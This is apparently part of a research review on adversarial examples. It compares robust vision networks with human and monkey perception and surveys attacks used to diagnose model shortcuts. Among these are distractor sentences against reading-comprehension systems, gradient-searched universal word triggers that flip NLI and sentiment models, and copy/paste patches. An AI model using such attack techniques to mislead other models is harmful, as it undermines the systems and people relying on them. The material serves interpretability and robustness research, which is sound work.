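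The simulation shows that none of the four networks closely matches people, but not how far they are from doing so. Four networks that each matched people on nearly all images, but had different rare errors, could also score about 50%, because the search looks for images that expose those errors. The search nearly always succeeded, which shows that such images exist for every pair of networks and every pair of classes tested.

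Networks that were not used to make an image give a better idea of how widespread the disagreement is, because their average agreement with people is not fixed in advance. On images made with the other three networks, each of the four agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. These agreed with people 60.7 to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, which is 14.0 percentage points above that average.

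So when two robust networks disagreed, a third chose the same category as people about two-thirds of the time. Some of the errors found by the search are specific to the targeted network, much like the peculiarities Feather and colleagues found with metamers. Others seem to be shared across networks, since otherwise the additional networks should have agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other.

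Even this comparison favours people somewhat. The researchers selected images on which at least one robust network confidently disagrees with most people, and networks with similar training may make similar mistakes. The 67.3% therefore does not estimate how often robust networks agree with people on ordinary pictures. Nobody searched for images on which two people confidently disagree. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that such a search might expose weaknesses in individual people, but it would be hard to run on a person.

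Among the 17 further networks, more robust ones did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues calculated rank correlations between two measures of agreement with people and the networks' size, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. All six correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant even in a single test, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Because all the networks were adversarially trained, with robust accuracies between 38.8% and 61.4%, the study cannot show whether robust networks agree with people more than standard ones do. Golan and colleagues' results suggest that they do.

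### How far from natural images robustness reaches

Reznik and colleagues reconcile their results with the earlier evidence by noting that adversarial training directly constrains the boundary between two classes only within a small distance of natural pictures. BigGAN's images can be much further away, so a robust network can share some of people's sensitivities and still categorize unfamiliar images differently from how people do.

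This account correctly describes what the training guarantees, but the training's effects extend further. Engstrom and colleagues found that robust networks' internal descriptions changed far outside the training budget, even for random patterns and unfamiliar classes. Gaziv and colleagues influenced how people categorized images with changes ten times as large as those their network had learned to resist. Adversarial training evidently changes which features a network responds to over a wide range of images. The two sets of results are compatible if the training makes those features more like people's without giving each one the weight people would, as in the example of the snout and ears.

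The type of training may also matter. Gaziv and colleagues got their best results with ℓ2 training, while Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Since ℓ∞-trained networks were worse at steering people, networks trained against ℓ2 attacks might do better on controversial images. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other kinds of robustness.

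As another possible remedy, Reznik and colleagues suggest generative classifiers, which model what the images of each class look like and choose the class that fits best. Training gives these classifiers some information about which images are typical of a class, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only how to tell the classes apart. In Golan and colleagues' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, generative classifiers predicted people's answers better than ordinary ones. Nobody has yet tested whether they agree better with people on controversial images at the scale of ImageNet.

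The disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found are not enough to show that a network uses shortcuts. Many of the images mix features of two classes, and the only standard for the correct answer is what most people say. A network might call an image a lion because of a savannah-like background, which would be a shortcut. It might also recognize lions by their manes and faces, as people do, but give those features too much weight when they appear on something shaped like a truck. A test with swapped backgrounds, like ImageNet-9, could help tell these cases apart.

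## Whether the same perturbations sway people

Changes guided by a robust network can alter what people see in a picture. But the panda argument is about the fainter changes that fool ordinary networks, and it relies on the assumption that these don't affect people's judgement. If they do, human vision may also use the patterns that the attack alters.

### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

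Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked 38 people to sort pictures into one of two classes, such as cat and dog. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. People make mistakes under these conditions even with unaltered pictures, so a weak influence on their judgement can change the error rate.

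The researchers could not compute an attack on a brain, so they relied on perturbations transferring from neural networks to people. They built each perturbation to fool ten convolutional networks at once, with a layer in front of the networks that imitates the blurring of the retina. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, a clearly visible change. As a control, they flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which preserves its statistics but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two other networks.

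People made more mistakes with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones. In another condition, neither answer was right. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the target class more than half the time, which would not happen if the perturbation only made the picture harder to see.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) calculate that the perturbation budget used by Elsayed and colleagues amounts to an ℓ2 length of 48.7. Tramèr and colleagues needed only 19 to change an image of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple. Because a budget this large could change the correct answer, Elsayed and colleagues relied on the judgement of people with unlimited time to establish that it had not.

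Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report a brief-display experiment, in which the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with aligned perturbations than with flipped ones. It had the same perturbation budget and number of participants as the earlier experiment, both overall and for each pair of classes, so it is apparently the same experiment and not a replication. They caution that an aligned perturbation may cover up details that a flipped one leaves visible. When 50 people could look at the cat and dog images for as long as they liked, their error rate was still 13.5% with the aligned version and 8.9% with the control, so some of the effect in the brief displays may come from hidden details.

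### Nearly identical pictures with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 steps, and no time limit. People saw two versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat.

The side-by-side design makes a weak influence measurable. Suppose a picture of an omelette gives 10 units of evidence for "omelette" and a perturbation adds 0.1 units for "cat". Someone naming the object will always answer "omelette". When two versions of the omelette appear together, the 10 units are the same in both, so the 0.1 can determine which one the person picks as more like a cat.

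The table shows what the pairs contained, with "cat" as the example. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for how much more than 50% of the time people chose the version that the networks favoured.

| One version | Other version | People | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to be more cat-like | The same cat, perturbed to be less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object with the perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
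| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object, perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each comparison has a weakness that another one avoids. In the comparison of two cats, people might have chosen the sharper picture. Mirroring the perturbation preserved its statistics but made the distortion less noticeable, although a control experiment indicated that people did not base their choices on distortion. In the comparison of two targets, the researchers asked both questions about the same pair, and people's choices shifted with the question, so a general preference for one picture cannot explain the result. But "Which of these two omelettes looks more like a cat?" is a strange question, and people may have understood it differently.

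The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and was already present at 2 steps. At that size, people comparing two targets chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to build the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect in people is easy to miss, because a rate of 52% is two standard errors above chance only with about 2,500 choices, even if all of them are independent. When people had to classify single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

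### What the bias consists of

To find out which properties of a network matter, Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one based on self-attention, the mechanism in Transformers that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. On pictures whose shape and texture suggested different classes, the self-attention network classified by shape somewhat more often (46.9% against 41.7%). Another 396 people then saw two versions of a picture, one perturbed using each network towards the same class, and chose the one that looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention network's version 60 to 63% of the time.

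That network's perturbations contained stronger edges and tended to follow the contours of the original object. People's preference also correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength. People are therefore plausibly responding in part to shape, but the two networks differ in other ways too. When the researchers tested each network's perturbations separately, the biases were 51.5% for the convolutional network and 52.5% for the other, too close to establish a difference.

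If people respond mainly to edges, their bias need not mean that they share a network's sensitivity to non-robust features. Goh pointed out in a comment on the relabelling experiments that an attack also shifts visible, robust features slightly towards the target class. A perturbation could sway people because it contains faint cat-like contours, while most of its effect on the network comes from patterns that people ignore. Separating these effects would require perturbations that each contain only one kind of feature.

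### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people who know that a network has mislabeled an image can work out which label it gave. In most of their eight experiments, people saw a mislabeled image and guessed the network's label. Many of the images were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network labels with high confidence as familiar objects. Zhou and Firestone reported that up to 98% of people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict, and concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to machine errors.

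Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine. Much of the difference comes from how each team measured agreement. Zhou and Firestone counted the people who did better than chance, however slightly, while Dujmović and colleagues calculated the share of images on which an average person agreed with the machine.

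| Task | People counted as agreeing | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| One of eight images resembling television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, guessing produces one match on average, so anyone with at least two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. About 45% of people who couldn't see the images would also count as agreeing. None of the 335 people who did either version of this task matched the machine on as many as half of the images.

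Agreement between people and the network also depends on which wrong labels people are offered. One image contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it a volcano. People may well choose "volcano" if the alternatives are random, because volcanoes are at least partly orange. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve about equally well. Over ten such images, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with the closer ones, while guessing would give 25%. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this problem and used the network's second-ranked label as the alternative. But the network had more than 99% confidence in its top label, so the second was not necessarily the one people would find hardest to reject.

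People's agreement with the network also depends on the image. For each of the same ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues selected the fooling images that looked most and least like the named object. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, though the network was equally confident about both. On new static-like images made to fool two ImageNet networks, people agreed with the networks only at chance level. Choosing images on which ten networks mostly agreed did not improve human agreement. With closely matched alternatives, two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time.

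The two sets of results are compatible. A fooling image often shares a colour or a curve with the object in the network's label, so people can rule out labels that don't fit. But they can rarely identify the object from the image alone, whereas they could recognise a volcano in a photograph whatever other labels were offered. The evidence therefore favours Dujmović and colleagues on how far people and networks agree.

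The panda argument depends on faint changes to ordinary photographs, and neither study provides much evidence about them. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but suggest that the limits of the eye might be the reason. If the eye doesn't register a perturbation, people's unchanged answers are no evidence of how they recognize pandas. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail after changes that people can easily see, such as a new colour or pose, so acuity cannot be the main difference between networks and people. The objection still holds for the faintest attacks, and it makes people's unchanged answers weaker evidence of which features they use.

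### Attacks on neurons in monkeys

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to alter images of human faces so that they would be taken for monkey faces, and the reverse. They tested the images on face-selective neurons in two monkeys and on people who had ample time to look. Attacks built on 14 networks had almost no effect on the neurons or the people. Attacks built on a model fitted to the monkeys' neurons worked better, and with the largest changes people judged 64% of the altered human faces to be monkey faces.

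The best method needed a root-mean-square change of about 27 brightness steps per pixel value to change half of people's answers for human faces, compared with 1.4 for the networks. Yuan and colleagues think this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because an attack on a network is much easier to optimize.

Guo and colleagues improved the attack on neurons by repeating it over six days. They fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses of 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and used PGD to find small changes to pictures that should alter each site's response. They then showed the monkey the changed pictures and refitted the model. They compared the change in each site's response with its normal variation across pictures, and did the same for units near the output of several networks.

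Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. Perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 1 already had an effect, although people could barely detect them. For comparison, changing one pixel from black to white has a length of 1.73. At an average length of 4, pictures from a site's least preferred category drove it as strongly as pictures from its most preferred one.

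Guo and colleagues ask how primate vision can seem so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) answer in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not. If a decision averages 100 neurons, an attack that affects only one of them moves the average by a hundredth of that neuron's change. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the perturbations did not fool the monkey, but nobody tested this.

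In the later paper *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used nearly invisible image perturbations to raise the activity of several chosen neural sites at once in three macaques, while leaving the other recorded sites mostly unchanged. The typical shift was 2.7 standard deviations of a site's normal responses. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity may correspond to much the same percept, but they did not test what the monkeys perceived. They also recorded only about ten sites at a time, in an area with roughly 10 million neurons.

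*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* describes attacks on models fitted to human brain scans, and notes that the effect of such perturbations on actual human brain responses is unknown.

### Why the comparison is unequal

Computing the gradient for an attack requires the strength of every connection, which nobody knows for a brain. The alternative is to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording the response. Guo and colleagues showed five pictures a second. At that rate, one pass through a picture's 150,528 values would take more than eight hours, even without the repetitions needed to average out noise. PGD would require another pass at every step because it needs a new gradient each time.

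Researchers attack a model that stands in for the brain. The result depends on how good the model is, so the effects measured on brains are lower bounds on what such perturbations can do. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, perturbations of length 1 became 2.7 times as effective between the second day and the sixth, as the model learned from more recordings. The macaque study of 2025 included a simulation that replaced the monkey's neurons with units from the stand-in network itself. Even with as much fitting data as ImageNet provides, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was only a fifth of what the fitted model predicted.

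The comparison between 52% and 85.3% is fairer, because neither the people nor the test network was used to build the attack. But the test network resembled the attacked networks far more than a person does. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why people with unlimited time resist such attacks. Feedback connections in the brain may make people robust, or people may be vulnerable to other attacks that cannot be found using networks without such connections.

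Gaziv and colleagues' results with robust networks provide some support for the second possibility. Changes of length 30 made with these networks disrupted most of people's answers, and display times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. The 16-step perturbations of Veerabadran and colleagues, which have a length of at most 28, rarely changed the category people saw. So attacks built on ordinary networks affect people much less than changes of this size can.

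Whether the larger effect counts as fooling people depends on how a wrong answer is defined. Elsayed and colleagues could call a hurried answer wrong because unhurried people gave a different one, but there is usually no further standard for judging the answers of people with unlimited time. If a change leads them to see a cat, researchers normally conclude that the picture now shows a cat. By that standard, people cannot be vulnerable, however sensitive they are to such changes.

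### From vulnerable to foreign

Vulnerability to adversarial attack is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that a network uses features foreign to people. A change of 2 brightness steps can tilt people's choices in the direction that networks predict, so at least part of what the attack alters also matters to people. Reznik and colleagues point out that partial correspondence between two systems is enough for a perturbation to transfer from one to the other, as in the example of the snout and ears.

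Still, this evidence can decide a network's answer while barely affecting a person's. Designers who want a classifier to weigh evidence as people do have reason to regard this as a fault in the network.

A sensitivity shared with people does not show that a network avoids shortcuts either, because people use them too. Elsayed and colleagues removed pictures with large green lawns from the cat and dog task because nearly all of them showed dogs, and participants might have answered by colour. A network that learned to do the same would be using a shortcut that comes naturally to people.

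## What the content of an attack shows about a model's strategy

The change an attack makes to an input can be evidence about a model's strategy, even when the attack's success alone is not. If a network that sorts cats from dogs calls a cat a dog after a green lawn is pasted behind it, the mistake suggests that the network associates lawns with dogs, which a researcher can test on other pictures. A faint perturbation that causes the same mistake doesn't suggest such a specific rule, because it might exploit a predictive pattern, interference between features, or a quirk of the decision boundary near that one picture.

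Four properties make an attack informative in this way:

- A person can name the change. Ordinary perturbations look like noise or mild texture, so Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, built attacks from recognizable features instead.
- The same change works on many inputs. An attack on a single input may exploit something peculiar to it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for words that mislead a model whatever text they accompany.
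- The change breaks a rule that somebody predicted. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that such systems mostly match words, and wrote sentences to mislead a system that does.
- An independent intervention confirms the rule. The researchers behind *UNMASK* edit a suspected cue out of ordinary text and measure whether the model's prediction changes.

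The last property matters most because attacks usually add evidence, whereas a model relies on a cue only if it needs the cue to answer correctly. Suppose a network gets 5 units of evidence for "dog" from a dog's shape and 1 from an ordinary lawn, and answers "dog" when the total is above 3. An unnaturally vivid lawn that provides 4 units would make it call a cat a dog. But removing the lawn from a picture of a real dog wouldn't change the answer, because the shape alone provides 5.

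### Patches made of recognizable features

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They did not change pixels directly. They changed the numbers inside BigGAN, an image generator, while it drew a small patch, and then pasted the patch into a picture. The search looks for the change δ that minimizes the average of

L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + R(A(x, δ, t, l))

Here A pastes the patch into picture x at location l after a random transformation t. C is the network, L is its loss for the target class, and R penalizes fine, high-frequency patterns. The average covers many pictures and locations, so the patch can't depend on the details of any one picture.

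Patches designed to make the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, so Casper and colleagues guessed that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. But a generated patch might also contain patterns that people overlook, and those patterns might cause the error. To rule this out, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light, which has coloured circles but which nobody had optimized, into pictures of bees. In one picture, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

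They describe this as a proof of concept. A person had to spot the circles and think of traffic lights. Their examples are the six pictures out of 50 in which the pasted object raised the network's confidence most.

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated the search. For each pair of classes, the program generates ten patches as before. From 265,457 other images, nearly all of them natural, it then picks the 300 that produce the most similar activations near the network's output, leaving out any that the network itself might assign to the target class. It pastes these into 50 pictures and keeps the ten images that work best as patches. The method reproduced all nine copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet networks that the researchers knew of.

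The researchers also ran the attack on every ImageNet class, targeting the five classes that the network most confused with each one. Of the 50,000 natural patches this produced, about 6.9% raised the rate of the intended mistake by at least 50 percentage points, compared with 10.4% of squares cut from real pictures of the target class after similar screening. An unrelated object therefore sometimes works nearly as well as part of the target object. Between clothing and traffic objects, which have little in common, only one natural patch in 1,000 was this effective.

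Failures that are easy to describe can still have different causes. Casper and colleagues attribute some of their findings to biases in the data, such as cats that make the network label envelopes as cartons, or young children who make it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. These look like shortcuts, since cats plausibly appear often in pictures of cartons, and children in pictures of tricycles. Other failures seem to come from the way the network represents things. Black and white birds made it output "killer whale", and red or orange cars made it output "fiddler crab". Cars are unlikely to be common in photographs of crabs, so these failures look more like the result of overlapping features than of an incidental correlation. The researchers sorted the cases by judgement, but it would be better to measure the correlations directly, for example by counting how often cats appear in the training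 pictures of cartons.

Even a correct explanation of this kind does not establish how much the network relies on the cue. The traffic light shows that coloured circles can shift the network's classification of a bee towards "fly", but not that the network uses circles to recognize real flies. Covering round, colourful things in ordinary pictures of flies would test that.

### Clues from a simpler network

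Attacks that reveal a network's strategy are easier to find when its reasoning is visible. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for shortcuts in a simple network and tried them on a more complex one. The simple one was a BagNet, which scores small squares of a picture separately and averages the scores, so each square's contribution to the result is visible. The more complex one was a standard ResNet-50. They trained both to detect whether a street scene contains a car, and both were about 97% accurate.

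The researchers then selected squares that were in the top 1% for evidence of a car but contained no part of one, according to the dataset's pixel-by-pixel labels. Some showed rubbish bins or a kerb. The researchers copied each square to 198 positions in its own picture, one at a time. On pictures without cars, this raised the BagNet's rate of false "car" answers from 37% to 65%, and the ResNet-50's from 10% to 20%.

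Pasting anything into a picture creates artificial edges, which might mislead a network by themselves. To measure this, Rosenzweig and colleagues also pasted in random squares without cars, squares with their pixels shuffled, and squares filled with their average colour. All of these caused fewer mistakes than the intact squares, so most of the effect came from what the squares showed. The ResNet-50 was most sensitive to squares in the lower part of the picture, where cars usually are, and hardly sensitive to squares above street level.

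The two networks had the same training data and nearly the same accuracy, yet the squares raised the rate of false answers by 28 percentage points in one and 10 in the other. The simple network can therefore suggest what to test in the more complex one, but the two may not share the same shortcuts. Some squares may also not be spurious cues. Rosenzweig and colleagues mention that a window in a building can pass for part of a car. A network that makes this mistake may be relying on car windows, which are a legitimate feature, but recognizing them badly.

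### Borrowing features from a robust network

Adversarial training offers another way to find features that people can name, because individual neurons in the resulting networks often respond to things that people recognize. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used these neurons as detectors of visual features. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they ranked the neurons just before the output of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by their importance to the class. A neuron's importance was its average activation on pictures that the network assigned to that class, multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class score.

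Five people then judged each of the top five neurons per class. They saw the five pictures that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more. From these, they decided whether the neuron was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 neurons responded to something other than the main object, and Singla and Feizi counted these as spurious. For the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious.

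So far, this describes the robust network. To find out whether ordinary networks use the same features, Singla and Feizi collected 65 pictures per feature and added noise where the feature appeared:

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

The mask m is close to 1 where the neuron responds and close to 0 elsewhere. The operation ⊙ multiplies m by random noise z pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Noise was used instead of blacking the regions out because a network might fail on a black shape just from never having seen one.

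A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on a spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. Across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

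This test is better evidence of reliance than a successful attack, because it disturbs a cue already in ordinary pictures instead of adding one. Noise can still lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the cue. For example, water covers more of a picture than a duck's head does, so noise on the water disturbs more of the picture. Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they compared disturbances of similar overall size, which makes this explanation less likely. They call their measure incomplete because their method cannot find cues that have no specific location in the picture and considers only the features that one robust network learned.

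### Sentences that answer a different question

Changing a single word in a text can change the correct answer, so attackers have no faint perturbation that they can safely apply everywhere. Jia and Liang avoided this problem by adding a sentence and leaving everything else unchanged. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph.

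The main method starts from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program swaps "ABC" for "NBC" and "domestic" for "foreign", picks a fake answer of the right type, and turns the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." People correct the grammar and discard any sentence that answers the original question. The attack then appends to the paragraph whichever remaining sentence lowers the model's score the most.

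Across 16 systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but part of this drop is because the score counts only the worst of several attempts. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while one of the better systems still fell from 80.0 to 46.9.

The mistakes fit the rule that Jia and Liang had predicted. When an attack made one of their four main systems fail, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The systems did better when the question shared a long run of words with the original paragraph, which would help a system that matches words. They also did better on short questions, perhaps because changing one word of a short question leaves little for the added sentence to match.

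Jia and Liang also tried a stronger attack, which searched for any ten words, grammatical or not, that would lower a system's score. It reduced the four main systems' average score to 6.7, versus 31.3 with the readable sentences. But it was more specific to the system it targeted. Words chosen to mislead one system cut that system's score to 4.8, while a closely related system still scored 46.4 on them. The stronger attack was therefore less informative about what the systems had in common.

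Training one system on paragraphs with added sentences raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. The retrained system scored only 39.2 when the added sentence came at the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers, replacing one shortcut with another. These systems date from 2017, so their scores don't indicate how current models would perform, but the same check applies to any model that has learned to resist a particular attack.

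### Words that work on any input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short sequences of words, called triggers, that push a model towards a chosen answer on any input. Their search starts with a filler word and repeatedly replaces it. If e is the list of numbers that represents the current word in the model and e′ is the list for a candidate, then replacing one with the other changes the loss for the chosen answer by approximately

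(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of that loss, averaged over a batch of examples. The search tries the candidates with the lowest values and keeps the best.

One of their tasks was SNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis made one model answer "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs whose correct answer was "entailment". Across three models, accuracy on these pairs fell from about 90% to at most 0.5%, although the researchers had used only two of the models to find the trigger.

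This result should be interpreted cautiously because "nobody" might change the meaning of the hypothesis. Other triggers, such as "championship", are harder to explain that way. "Championship" contradicts nothing in most sentences, yet it reduced accuracy to below 1% in all three models. Still, it might add information that the first sentence doesn't support, which would make "neither" the right answer in some cases.

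Wallace and colleagues then looked for the triggers in the training data. They measured how strongly each word goes with each answer by its pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, answer) = log [ p(word, answer) / (p(word) · p(answer)) ]

Pointwise mutual information between a word and an answer is zero when the two are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked highest, and the other triggers also tended to be associated in the dataset with the answers they produce. The researchers then used these statistics to choose words without attacking a model. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the hypothesis reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.45% and 3.77%. The dataset statistics thus predicted how the model would fail, which is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original attack.

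Other triggers were less revealing. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of film reviews reduced a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, but the words don't suggest a testable rule that would explain why the trigger works on so many reviews.

For reading comprehension, the dataset's statistics explained only part of the attacks' success. Triggers for "why" questions contained "because", as expected, but attacks built from the most predictive words in the data worked much less well than the optimized ones. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" questions succeeded every time. The model was apparently choosing whatever looked like a person, a date or a place in a suitable context.

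#### A shortcut that triggers cannot reach

Triggers rarely pushed the SNLI models towards "entailment". The best ones lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models use a different shortcut for this answer, choosing "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this shortcut, because no single word increases the overlap in every pair. A model may therefore resist an attack only because the attack cannot produce the cue the model relies on.

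In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS, a test for this heuristic. It includes pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it. The researchers chose in advance which correlation to break, as a test for shortcuts requires.

*UNMASK* reports that BERT, a language model from 2018, classifies roughly 84% of ordinary test pairs correctly after standard training on MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI. On HANS it scores about 52%, where guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa, which has the same basic design but more extensive pretraining, scores 74.5% on HANS.

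### From a suspected cue to a confirmed one

HANS depends on somebody thinking of the right heuristic. *UNMASK* describes a way to automate this step and then check whether a particular model uses the heuristic. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The researchers run these programs on the training data and keep the patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate samples. The statistical screen described earlier then removes the patterns that do not seem to affect the model's predictions.

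Passing the screen is not proof of reliance, because texts with the pattern may have something else in common. The researchers therefore edit the pattern out. Take the premise "She plays the piano every evening" and the hypothesis "She never plays the piano". Changing the hypothesis to "She avoids the piano entirely" removes "never" but keeps the contradiction. One language model writes such edits, the pattern's program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label has not changed. The measure of reliance is

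Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

Δp should be near zero if the model uses the meaning of the sentences, but its confidence in "contradiction" should fall if it relies on "never". The researchers count a pattern as confirmed when the average fall is statistically significant and larger than a set threshold.

Tests on MNLI covered ten patterns, including word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Pairing "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten in the data, but neither model relied on this pattern. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model uses it, even though such correlations predicted the SNLI triggers well.

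In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 6 did not keep the correct label. Edits also change more than the pattern, and when several patterns occur together the method usually removes them all, so Δp can overstate the effect of any one of them. The method can't find shortcuts that can't be written as a simple program, such as a dependence on topic or style.

As a check, the researchers applied the method to film reviews, where positive and negative words correlate with the label because they express it. They confirmed none of the 13 patterns they could test, which they regard as the correct result. But an edit that keeps a review positive has to replace one positive word or phrase with another. A model that only counted positive words would also pass this test, so the result is weak evidence of how the model reads reviews.

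Retraining BERT to depend less on the confirmed patterns raised its HANS score by 12.6 percentage points to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs by at most 1.2 points. Other people had written HANS for a different purpose, so the improvement is fairly independent evidence that BERT had been using at least some of the patterns.

The researchers also searched for patterns in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score the answers of other language models. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals were associated with whether an answer was preferred or rejected, with an odds ratio of 161. Length and formatting also correlated with people's preferences in several parts of the benchmark. The researchers analyzed only the data and did not test any reward model, so their analysis shows which shortcuts such a model could learn but not whether any model has learned them.

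### Transfer as a test of algorithm

The methods so far look for a cue, but an attack can also test a claim about the whole procedure a model follows. If two systems give the same output for every input, any attack must have the same effect on both. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* to test which algorithm transformers apply when they learn from examples in a prompt.

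Each prompt contains 40 examples of an unknown linear rule, y = w · x, where x is a list of 20 numbers, and then a new x for which the model has to predict y. The weights w are different in every prompt, so the model has to work them out from the examples. Earlier researchers had argued that a simplified one-layer transformer solves this task by taking one step of gradient descent, and that larger transformers in the style of GPT-2 use ordinary least squares, the standard formula for fitting a line. Much of the evidence was that the models' predictions agreed with the algorithms' on ordinary prompts.

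Agreement on ordinary prompts isn't enough to show which method a model uses, because different methods can give the same answer. Suppose y = wx, where x is a single number and w is 2, and the (x, y) examples are (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). With a suitable step size, one step of gradient descent estimates w as the average of xy. Least squares estimates it as the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². Both give 2, so both predict 2 for a new x of 1.

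Suppose an attacker wants the answer 10 and can change the x of the first example. Setting it to 17 makes the average of xy equal to (34 + 6)/4 = 10, so the attack on gradient descent succeeds. The sum of x² is now 292, so least squares gives 40/292, or about 0.14. The attack ruins both predictions, but only gradient descent gives the number the attacker chose. This is why Anwar and colleagues count an attack as transferring only when it produces the intended answer.

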